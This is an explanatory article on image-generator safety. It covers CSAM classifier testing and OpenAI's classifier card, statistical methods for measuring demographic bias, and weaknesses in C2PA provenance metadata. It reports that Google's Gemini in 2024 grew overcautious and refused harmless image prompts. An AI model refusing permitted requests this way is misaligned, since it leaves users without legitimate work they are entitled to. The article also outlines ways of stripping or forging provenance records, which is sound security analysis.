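Developers can test classifiers without handling CSAM if a body that is legally allowed to hold it keeps a test set on a closed server, runs the classifier there, and returns only the scores. François and colleagues propose that organisations such as NCMEC run such servers, and compare them to the secure systems that let researchers analyse medical records. This method can't measure how often a generator produces CSAM, because running the generator would create more of it.

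Only a change in the law would allow that measurement. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can produce the material. A tester without authorisation has no special legal protection, and a British authorisation would not protect a company's American staff from US law. OpenAI supports a bill in New York state, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would protect companies that take steps to "detect, classify, monitor and mitigate" harmful AI-generated content. That description doesn't clearly cover generating images as a test.

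### OpenAI's card for its CSAM classifier

Buyers of CSAM classifiers have had very little information about the products. In April 2026, François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material, and Thorn's and Google's accounted for most of the use that platforms disclose. A safety engineer typically couldn't find out whether a vendor had trained on real CSAM or combined nudity and age detection, let alone how often the product failed. As a result, some teams set the wrong thresholds and others gave up on the tools.

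Vendors can object that publishing more could teach offenders how to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that a service shouldn't depend on one detector. They are surely right about overall error rates, because a percentage gives an offender almost nothing to work with. But a detailed list of the images that a classifier misses could help offenders evade it.

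In November, OpenAI published a card for its CSAM classifier. ROOST calls it the first card for any such classifier. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled material from NCMEC's past cases, and reported results for both photographs and AI-generated images. The classifier also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators decide where to look first for a real child in danger.

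Most importantly, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the classifier's main signal missed 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other racial groups reported. An image of a Black child was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this result applies to real cases only if the test set resembles them. A developer could lower the classifier's threshold to catch more abuse images, but reviewers would then have to check more harmless ones.

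The classifier also performs worse on the youngest children, and OpenAI hadn't tested it on video. The age result shows why developers should test for a classifier's weaknesses rather than guess at them. A CSAM classifier can evidently have trouble with very young children, even though older teenagers are the obvious hard case for a system that estimates age.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including roughly 200 abusive ones, and the share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%. This would save reviewers a lot of work, but the estimate doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

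Three companies that tried the classifier early gave figures that measure different things and so can't be compared directly. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a measure of recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.

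Some of those who praised the card had a stake in the launch. ROOST built the classifier into Coop, and its founding president, Camille François, co-wrote the April call for model cards and the November article that praised OpenAI's. The article still discussed the racial gap openly, and its main argument for publication is sound. No other developer publishes a card, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier performs worse for Black children than competing classifiers do. ROOST has started its own research into the accuracy of these tools, and OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks.

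## Measuring demographic bias in generated images

Testers have to measure demographic bias over many pictures. Plenty of doctors are white men, so a single picture of a white male doctor is no evidence that a generator's defaults are biased, but fifty in a row from the prompt "a doctor" would be. The results depend heavily on how testers choose the prompts, label the faces and average the labels.

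### From prompts to percentages

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write underspecified prompts, meaning prompts that leave a person's sex, race and skin tone open.
2. Generate many images for each prompt, starting afresh each time so that earlier messages can't influence the picture.
3. Label the apparent sex, race and skin tone of the people shown, usually with a classifier.
4. Summarise the labels for each prompt, then across all the prompts.

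For 4o image generation, OpenAI used prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It doesn't say how many prompts it used.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse the measured gender bias. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested two commercial generators with four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time when asked for "a human being" but women 73% of the time when asked for "someone". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women for all four phrases.

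The number of images per prompt limits how small a skew the test can detect. If a generator draws men half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points with the 400 images that Balestrio made for each prompt and generator. It is about 22 points with 20 images and 31 with ten. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used ten images per model for each of 12 occupations, and found that the doctors were mostly men, the nurses were mostly women, and most of the people had light skin. Ten images are enough to notice a pattern that strong, but not to tell a generator that draws 60% men from one that draws 75%.

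### Labelling faces that belong to nobody

OpenAI cites FairFace for its race labels. FairFace is a collection of face photographs that the researchers Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo assembled to be roughly balanced across seven groups: White, Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern and Latino. A classifier trained on these photographs assigns a new face to the group it most resembles. The label describes only appearance, and testers can't check it against how the person identifies, because a generated face doesn't belong to a real person.

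For skin tone, OpenAI cites the Monk scale, a set of ten shades from light to dark devised by the sociologist Ellis Monk, but it reports only four bands (light, medium, dark and very dark) and doesn't say which shades go into each. Many earlier studies used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and distinguishes lighter tones better than darker ones. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found neighbouring Monk shades hard to tell apart when sampling colours from an image, and instead measured lightness on a continuous scale from 0 to 100.

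Mucher and colleagues also checked the race labels that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had assigned. Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the images themselves. They agreed with each other at 0.79 and with Gemini at 0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the Hispanic category was much lower, at 0.46, largely because Gemini gave that label to faces that the researchers considered White. Switching classifiers could therefore change a generator's reported share of Latino people even if the images stayed the same.

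Skin tone seems more objective because software can measure it, but lighting and makeup also affect the pixel values that the software reads. Balestrio tried to correct for lighting by using the background as a reference for white. The women in the sample still measured darker than the men, and Balestrio suspects this was partly because the generators had given the women blush.

Balestrio's figures also contain a contradiction that the paper doesn't discuss. The race classifier labelled 38 of the 1,600 GPT images as Black, but the colour measurement placed only four images in the three darker Fitzpatrick types. At least 34 of those 38 were therefore measured as one of the three lighter types. Some Black people have light skin, but 34 of 38 is such a high share that the classifier probably mislabelled faces, or the colour correction lightened them, or both.

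Testers have to label race to find out whether a generator draws only white doctors. Some people object to sorting faces into races, and there are good reasons not to treat the labels as facts about anybody. The categories vary from country to country, so a face that an American labels Latino might count as white in Argentina, and a single-label system has no place for someone of mixed descent. OpenAI's sex labels are similarly limited to male and female. Measuring skin tone alone avoids some of these problems, but a generator could pass by giving the same face ten different complexions. It seems best to report both race and skin tone, along with how often human labellers agreed with the classifier for each group. OpenAI publishes no such agreement figures for its bias tests.

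### What changed from DALL·E 3 to 4o

OpenAI ran the same tests on DALL·E 3 and 4o image generation. The table gives the share of people in each category.

| Label | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
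| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The sexes for DALL·E 3's groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI says it scaled the numbers to total 100%.)

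OpenAI concludes that 4o shows less bias than DALL·E 3 "across all of our metrics", but concedes that 4o still favours men and lighter skin. The white share of individuals fell sharply, from 90% to 67%, but nearly all of the difference went to one group, as the Black share rose by 19 points. The East Asian share fell from 7% to 2% among individuals and from 13% to 4% in groups. The three Asian categories total 4% of 4o's individuals, though more than half of the world's people live in East, South and Southeast Asia. Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin each made up less than 1% of the people drawn by either model.

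The numbers of men and women were much closer to even in pictures of groups than in pictures of individuals. A generator can include both a man and a woman in a picture of three builders, but a picture of one builder shows either a man or a woman.

### Why a 79/21 split scores 0.27

OpenAI prefers two summary measures to these raw shares. It calls one of them "skew", which is confusing because a higher score means less skew. The measure is Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how hard it is to predict the next item. If a generator draws category 1 with probability p₁, category 2 with probability p₂, and so on up to K categories, its entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 is:

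entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K

A category that never appears adds nothing to the sum. A generator that depicts only men scores 0, and one that depicts men and women equally often scores 1.

For a split of 79% men and 21% women, the entropy formula gives 0.74, which seems fairly balanced. OpenAI reports 0.27, probably because it calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results.

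Suppose a tester has ten prompts. For eight of them the generator always draws a man, and for the other two, perhaps "a nurse" and "a model", it always draws a woman. The pooled images are 80% male, with an entropy of 0.72. But the sex never varies within a prompt, so each prompt has an entropy of 0 and the average across prompts is also 0.

A different generator might draw men 80% of the time for each of the ten prompts. Its pooled entropy is also 0.72, and so is its average entropy per prompt. The two generators produce the same overall share of women, but the first assigns sex by job, and only the per-prompt average shows this.

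OpenAI's other figures fit the same explanation. An average taken prompt by prompt can't be higher than the entropy of the pooled images, and all six of the scores that OpenAI reports for 4o are lower:

| 4o image generation | Entropy of the pooled shares | Entropy reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, individuals | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Sex, groups | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Race, individuals | 0.53 | 0.36 |
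| Race, groups | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Skin tone, individuals | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Skin tone, groups | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The gap between the columns shows how much the prompt determines the result. For pictures of individuals, knowing the prompt removes nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty about the person's sex, but only about a third of the uncertainty about race. Even that third may be too high, because a small batch of images tends to look less varied than the generator really is, especially with seven categories. So whether 4o showed a man or a woman seems to have depended largely on what the person was doing or feeling. OpenAI doesn't publish results for individual prompts, so readers can't see which ones produced women.

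### How a lopsided prompt passes as mixed

OpenAI's other measure, the "frequency of heterogeneous outputs", is the share of prompts that produce more than one sex, race or skin tone across 20 images. For individuals, 4o produced both sexes for 46% of prompts, up from 35% with DALL·E 3. The figure rose from 52% to 85% for race and from 61% to 96% for skin tone. For groups, 4o scored 100% on all three.

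These numbers look good partly because the standard is so low. If a generator draws men with probability p, the chance that n images include both sexes is:

chance of a mixed result = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt yields men 95% of the time, the chance that 20 images all show men is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance that they all show women is negligible. The prompt therefore counts as mixed about 64% of the time, even though a user who asks for one picture has a 95% chance of getting a man.

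The score also rises with the number of images, as OpenAI acknowledges. With 100 images, the same prompt would count as mixed more than 99% of the time. For group pictures, 20 images of three people contain 60 faces. If each face had a 95% chance of being male, there would still be a 95% chance of at least one woman among them. Group pictures can therefore score 100% even when they are heavily skewed.

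Classifier errors inflate the score further, because a single wrong label can make a batch count as mixed. If the classifier mistakes one man in 50 for a woman, a prompt that produces only men will count as mixed a third of the time.

Balestrio's counts for GPT Image 1.5 make it possible to compare the two measures on real data:

| Prompt | Men | Entropy | Chance of both sexes in 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
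| "a human being" | 99.2% | 0.06 | 14% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 0.94 | Over 99% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 0.40 | 81% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.85 | Over 99% |

The prompt "an individual" produces images of men 92% of the time, yet it would usually pass OpenAI's test for mixed results. Its low entropy of 0.40 is a better indicator of the imbalance. Pooling again makes the results look more balanced, since the four prompts in the table have an entropy of 0.87 when combined but average only 0.56 when measured separately.

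The mixed-results score is more useful when it is low. With 4o, 54% of the prompts for individuals produced 20 people of the same sex. Women made up only 21% of the people drawn, so if every prompt counted equally, at most 21% of the prompts produced only women, and at least 33% produced only men. This is much more informative than "79% male", and OpenAI could have published it directly by giving the number of men for each prompt.

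### Choosing a target

These measures don't establish what the right shares would be. OpenAI says its data don't suggest a single "correct" balance, but it also says it will use higher entropy and more mixed results as key measures of progress. Entropy is highest when every category is equally common, so in practice OpenAI is measuring its distance from equal shares.

If pictures of doctors or judges show each group in equal shares, a child of any background might see someone similar in the role. But what counts as equal depends on the list of categories. With FairFace's seven labels, equal shares would make three-sevenths of the people East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian. If the tester merged those three labels into "Asian", only one-fifth would be Asian. A perfect score would therefore mean a different mix of people under each list, and neither mix matches any country's population.

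Testers can look up workforce statistics and use them as a target. A generator that matched them would not exaggerate the imbalance in a profession, but it would reproduce the effects of past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues give the example of US lawyers, 5% of whom are Black, and ask whether a generator should copy that figure or show a more equal future. Testers also have to choose which country's statistics to use, and many prompts, such as "a happy person", have no corresponding workforce statistics.

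OpenAI says its long-term goal is to match the results for underspecified prompts more closely to the user's location. This would suit a shopkeeper in Osaka who wants a poster with local-looking customers. It would work less well for members of a minority, who would mostly get images of the local majority, or for someone in London illustrating a textbook for Kenya.

The remaining option is to let users specify what they want in the prompt or in ChatGPT's personalisation settings. Few people would object to that, but a default is still needed because the problem arises when users haven't specified anything.

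Once a tester has chosen a target, total variation distance can measure how far a generator is from it. The tester adds up the absolute differences between the actual and target shares for each category, then halves the total. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, but only 21% of the doctors in a generator's images are. The generator's distance is 0.19 from the workforce and 0.29 from equal shares. The choice of target hardly matters here, because the generator shows too few women by either standard.

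The ranking of products can depend on whether a buyer wants images that match US demographics or show a wide range of skin tones. Mucher and colleagues compared Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell against US census figures. They wrote 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, such as "a person from Baltimore", and made 100 images for each prompt with each generator. Flux and Imagen had nearly identical average distances from the census, 0.310 and 0.312, while Stable Diffusion was much further away at 0.452. Yet Stable Diffusion produced the widest range of skin tones. Part of its distance came from showing a much higher share of Asian people than in the US population, which the researchers note would be closer to the world population.

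Mucher and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a target. They argue that US public bodies could face constitutional problems if they required AI companies to meet racial quotas, whereas publishing measurements is easier to defend. It seems sensible for public bodies to publish measurements and leave the standards to others, provided the measurements are detailed enough for a school or a company to apply its own.

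### The Gemini images of February 2024

A developer that pursues variety without regard to context can produce historically inaccurate images, as Google did in February 2024. Soon after its Gemini chatbot gained the ability to draw people, users asked it for German soldiers of 1943 and got Black and Asian people in Wehrmacht-style uniforms. It also drew American founding fathers who weren't white, and some users complained that it refused to draw white people even when asked. Google apologised and, on February 22, stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

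Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts. That August, Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again with a newer generator, at first for paying users.

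OpenAI's two summary measures would have given Gemini a better score for this mistake, because a multiracial set of founding fathers has higher entropy than an accurate one. A developer that tries to raise those scores therefore also needs to test prompts that should not produce varied images.

OpenAI's 4o report includes a test that used prompts such as "The founding fathers", where OpenAI considered the right demographics to be uniform and predictable, and measured how often the people in the images matched them. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o scored 97%. OpenAI says that 4o "saturates" the test, meaning that it has little room left to show improvement. OpenAI doesn't say whether the remaining 3% were bad images or bad labels. If they were bad images, and errors were equally likely for every prompt, a user who made 20 images would have a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong.

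The test covers only the easy cases. Many historical groups, such as the crew of an eighteenth-century merchant ship, were mixed to a degree that scholars know only roughly. An all-white crew might be as misleading as an evenly balanced one, and a test built on uniform answers can't be used to assess either. Another of OpenAI's examples, "A stereotypical Indian person", is an odd choice for a test of historical accuracy because the generator must reproduce a stereotype to pass. The test also excludes prompts in which the user specifies the demographics. OpenAI wants the model to follow those instructions even when the result is historically false, which would permit a deliberately multiracial cast for a school play about 1776.

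### Audits of newer generators

OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would improve 4o's results "in the coming months", but its later cards make this hard to check. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no bias tables. OpenAI's summary of the Images 2.6 card mentions capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance, but not bias.

Outside audits fill part of the gap. Balestrio's audit tested the versions available in late January 2026. Its classifier labeled as white 96.9% of the people drawn by GPT Image 1.5 and 95.9% of those drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Gemini drew women 94% of the time, while GPT drew men 71% of the time, so the combined figure of 62% women is not representative of either generator.

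GPT Image 1.5's 96.9% isn't comparable with the 67% that OpenAI reported for 4o, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's generators got worse. Balestrio used four generic phrases, a different classifier and the API, whereas OpenAI's prompts included occupations, and in ChatGPT the conversation can also shape the picture. Still, the new figure is bad enough that OpenAI should rerun its 2025 tests on its current product and publish the results.

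Imagen 4 Fast had the most lopsided results for Black people in the audit by Mucher and colleagues. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images as Black, or about 1%, although the researchers had chosen many of the occupations, places and surnames because they were common among particular racial groups, including Black Americans. Imagen's share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. Disagreements over the Hispanic label can't explain a gap that large. The researchers tested fast, cheap versions of all three generators, so the results may not hold for the more expensive ones.

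A generator can show the right number of people from each group and still portray some groups worse than others. Mucher and colleagues compared the faces within each racial category and found that, in all three generators, faces labelled Black resembled one another more than faces in other categories did. A set of images might therefore include enough Black people but give them much the same face.

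In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators depict some demographic groups as more attractive than others, a difference that demographic counts would miss. They gave 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 prompts that named a sex, an occupation and one of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups, but never mentioned looks. They then scored 51,300 generated faces with software trained to predict how attractive people would find them. On both main scoring systems, every generator's White faces scored higher on average than its Black and Nigerian ones.

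To test whether the scoring software itself is biased toward white faces, Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real people. White faces scored higher in the photographs by 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations on the two systems, but the gaps among generated faces were larger, at 0.61 and 0.74. The software's bias therefore can't explain the whole difference, unless it scores generated faces differently from photographs.

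The audit also shows why automated scores need checking against human ratings. The software's scores indicated that successive versions of Midjourney, another popular generator, were losing their tendency to make people better-looking than those in real photographs. Human raters found that the gap grew, from 0.97 points on a seven-point scale in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8. The software's scores matched human ratings only moderately well overall, and the audit's ranking of racial groups relies on the software.

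Unrealistically attractive faces may also affect how people judge real candidates. In a hiring simulation with 570 US adults, participants who had seen AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The experiment used the most attractive generated faces, so it doesn't show how much harm typical generated images would do.

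## Signed metadata

A developer's filters have no effect on an image once a user has saved it, but the developer can still help people find out where the image came from by attaching a signed record to the file. OpenAI, Google and several camera makers follow a standard for such records from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose other members include Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The record is technically called a manifest, and products show it to users as Content Credentials.

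Photographs have long contained metadata such as the date and location, but anybody can change ordinary metadata without leaving a trace. Changes to a manifest are detectable because it is signed.

### Making and checking a manifest

A manifest begins with assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide based on version 2.4 of the standard, lists what the generator of a new AI image has to record: that it created the image, when it did so, the name of the software, and a source type from a fixed vocabulary. The usual type for an image made entirely by a model is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". The developer can add details such as the model's name and how much a person guided it.

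Another assertion contains a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short number that software calculates from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method gives a 256-bit number for a file of any size, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different number. (The perceptual hashes used to find known CSAM stay the same or nearly the same after small changes to an image.) The probability that an altered file would match the original hash by chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷.

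The software then gathers the hashes of all the assertions into a "claim" and signs it. The signer calculates the signature from the claim using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature fits this exact claim and that the holder of the private key made it. One signature protects the whole record, because the claim contains the hash of every assertion, and one assertion contains the hash of the picture.

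A public key doesn't show who owns it, so a certification authority signs a certificate that links the key to a named company. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA-approved products must use a certificate that traces back to an authority on this list.

A program that checks a manifest therefore has to do four things:

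1. Calculate the file's hash again and compare it with the one in the manifest.
2. Do the same for each assertion, using the hashes in the claim.
3. Check the signature on the claim with the public key.
4. Trace the certificate back to an authority on the trust list.

The fourth check matters because a fraudster can create their own certificate in OpenAI's name and use it to sign a manifest that would pass the first three checks.

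### From ChatGPT to a screenshot

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded high street and downloads the result. ChatGPT attaches a signed manifest to the file. Anyone who checks the manifest can see that OpenAI signed it, that an AI model made the picture and when, and that the file hasn't changed since.

The user then opens the picture in an editor that supports the standard and crops out a garbled shop sign. The old hash no longer matches the picture, so the editor writes a second manifest. It records that the editor opened an existing picture and that a person cropped it. It also contains a new hash and the signature of the editor's maker. The editor keeps OpenAI's manifest inside the file as the record of an "ingredient".

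Someone who checks the cropped file sees both steps but can't fully verify the first. OpenAI's signature on its claim is still valid, but the original pixels are gone, so nobody can confirm from this file that OpenAI's manifest belonged to this picture. C2PA explains that the editor does that check when it opens the picture and records the result. The evidence that the flood picture is AI-generated therefore depends on the editor as well as on OpenAI.

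An editor that doesn't support the standard might drop the manifest, leaving nothing to check. Or it might keep the old manifest, whose hash would no longer match the cropped image, and a checking program would report a change even though the crop was harmless.

Next, the user uploads the cropped picture to a social network. Platforms usually make their own compressed copy, so the hash no longer matches even if the platform copies the manifest across. To keep a valid record, the platform would have to add its own manifest, as the editor did, but many platforms don't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists most upload routes among the things that strip credentials. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of sending a picture as a Facebook message and downloading it again, which removes the manifest.

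If a platform reads the manifest before compression strips it from the picture, the site can display an "AI" label, but anyone who downloads the picture and checks it would find no manifest. Platforms also have a financial reason to discard manifests, which Goedecke puts at tens or hundreds of kilobytes per file. At 100 kilobytes each, manifests for the 4 billion images that people make with OpenAI's tools each week would take up 400 terabytes.

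Finally, another user takes a screenshot. The phone makes a new file from the pixels on the display, so the manifest is lost even if the platform kept it. A checking program finds no Content Credentials, as it would for most genuine photographs.

The screenshot can even acquire a valid manifest if somebody opens it in the supporting editor and saves it. The editor then signs a record that it opened a picture of unknown origin. Every check passes, and the record contains no mention of AI. A viewer would be wrong to take the Content Credentials badge as a sign that the picture is real.

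The standard's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest elsewhere and find it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image. OpenAI's images also contain a SynthID watermark, which can survive some changes that remove metadata.

### What a valid manifest proves

A valid manifest proves that the holder of a particular key signed its statements and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since, but not that the statements are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest can attribute an AI-generated image to a human author and still be cryptographically valid.

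*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have warned anyone who checked the picture. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation.

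The reverse deception, discrediting a genuine photograph, is easier. Somebody can ask an AI tool to make a trivial change to the photograph, and the tool will add a truthful record that AI was involved. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of trick a "reversal" attack and recommend that checking sites show where the picture was edited. The standard lets an editing tool record the location, for example as a rectangle around a tree it removed, but doesn't require it to. On its help page, OpenAI warns that its signals alone don't show how much of a picture its tools generated or edited.

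A missing manifest proves very little, because the picture may come from a generator that doesn't use the standard, or may be a screenshot of a picture from one that does. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, and says it doesn't want a two-tier system in which unsigned pictures count as less trustworthy.

Golaszewski and colleagues, whose team included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, studied versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and concluded that it fails to meet even its own security goals. Besides the problem with revoked certificates, they found that:

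- Some parts of a file can be outside the hash's protection. They changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.
- An attacker can replace the timestamp, which is supposed to show when somebody signed the file.
- Some records stop working. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

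The timestamp problem affects how the standard handles expiring certificates. Under C2PA's full specification, *Content Credentials*, people can keep validating a signature indefinitely if a trusted timestamp shows that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. That works only if the timestamp is present and nobody has replaced it.

These flaws matter more for photographs than for AI images. Someone who wants to hide that a picture came from ChatGPT can simply take a screenshot instead of attacking the cryptography. Forging a signature is worth the effort when someone wants to pass off a fake as a camera photograph. It is therefore reasonable to treat OpenAI's signature as good evidence that one of its tools processed a file, but to want more evidence before accepting a signed news photograph as genuine. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard yet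 for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

### OpenAI, Google and the conformance programme

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024 and later added them to 4o image generation and Sora. It also joined C2PA's steering committee. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026) that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product".

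The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that to get that status, a company signs a legal agreement with C2PA, supplies evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. C2PA then adds the product to a public list. C2PA says this ensures that products meet "stringent" requirements. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that in the first phase companies only had to state that they complied, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still relied largely on companies' own reports, and that nobody examined a product's source code or how it worked.

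OpenAI's new status lets other companies' software recognise its signature through the official trust list. This has become more important since January 1, 2026, when C2PA froze the interim list that earlier products had used. The status doesn't show that an independent tester has confirmed that every OpenAI image is issued with a correct manifest.

Coverage is also incomplete. OpenAI's help page says that images from both ChatGPT and the API contain Content Credentials, except those from API models that the company will soon retire, including GPT Image 1 and 1.5. Images from an app that still uses one of those models may therefore lack Content Credentials.

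Google's Gemini chatbot adds C2PA manifests to the images it generates, and its Pixel 10 phones use the same standard to sign photographs. YouTube, which Google owns, lets creators contest most automatic AI labels, but not those based on C2PA metadata showing that a video is fully AI-generated, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. A creator would therefore find it hard to correct a mistake by the tool that wrote the metadata.

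### Which platforms label the images

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested whether platforms act on this metadata. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. In *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, IPTC, the news-industry body that maintains the vocabulary of source types, compared which metadata the platforms seemed to read.

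| Platform | AI content labelled | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some images from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each seem to have missed a third of the labels because they didn't recognise one developer's content. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the unsigned metadata that Meta used. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret Google's manifests, which used a different version of the standard from OpenAI's. A platform with both companies' abilities might have labelled nearly everything in the test.

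Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that the company didn't seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own AI website. It put the source type in an ordinary metadata field instead. Instagram, which Meta owns, read that field but not C2PA manifests, so it missed OpenAI's and Google's images.

The IPTC recommends that AI companies use both signed and unsigned metadata so that more platforms will notice at least one. Young and colleagues warn that people can easily manipulate unsigned metadata, and want platforms to distinguish it clearly from signed records. The two recommendations are compatible. Ordinary users who post AI pictures usually have no reason to tamper with the unsigned field, so platforms that read it would label many more images correctly, but they shouldn't present it as verified.

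The platforms had done worse in Indicator's first test, in October 2025, when they labelled 169 of 516 posts (33%). Pinterest did best of the five, labelling 55%. By March every platform except Instagram had improved. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, after both tests, though Meta's example suggests that membership does not guarantee that a platform will label posts.

Indicator counted labels but didn't check whether manifests survived. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform may therefore have read the manifest even if it showed no label, and a labeled picture may still lose its manifest when someone downloads it. Testing whether manifests survive would require downloading each post and checking the file. The results will matter more from January 2027,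 when California will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible and let users inspect it.

### Privacy and authorship

Some people have good reasons not to attach their names to a picture. A witness who films police violence may want a court to trust the footage without the police learning who shot it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, accepts that the standard could lead to loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. World Privacy Forum also objects that a missing manifest can count against a picture. If so, using the standard will become less voluntary as more pictures have manifests.

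C2PA's core standard has left out people's identities since version 2.0 in January 2024. The signature belongs to the company that made the camera or software, so every picture made with ChatGPT has the same signer, OpenAI. A photographer who wants credit can add a separate "identity assertion", defined in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024). People can also remove sensitive assertions with an editor that supports this, and the new manifest records the removal.

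Leaving out a person's name deals with the most obvious danger, but a time, a place and a camera model may still be enough to identify somebody. Thumbnails are another risk. If the first manifest contains a small copy of the original photograph, a bystander's face may remain in the file's history even after someone crops it out of the image.

The standard allows developers to store the full prompt and any reference pictures in an AI image's manifest, which could help a researcher reproduce the image. But anyone who received the file could then read a prompt such as "my daughter Emma outside her school in Leeds". C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and tells developers to get the writer's consent. OpenAI says its provenance signals contain no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt.

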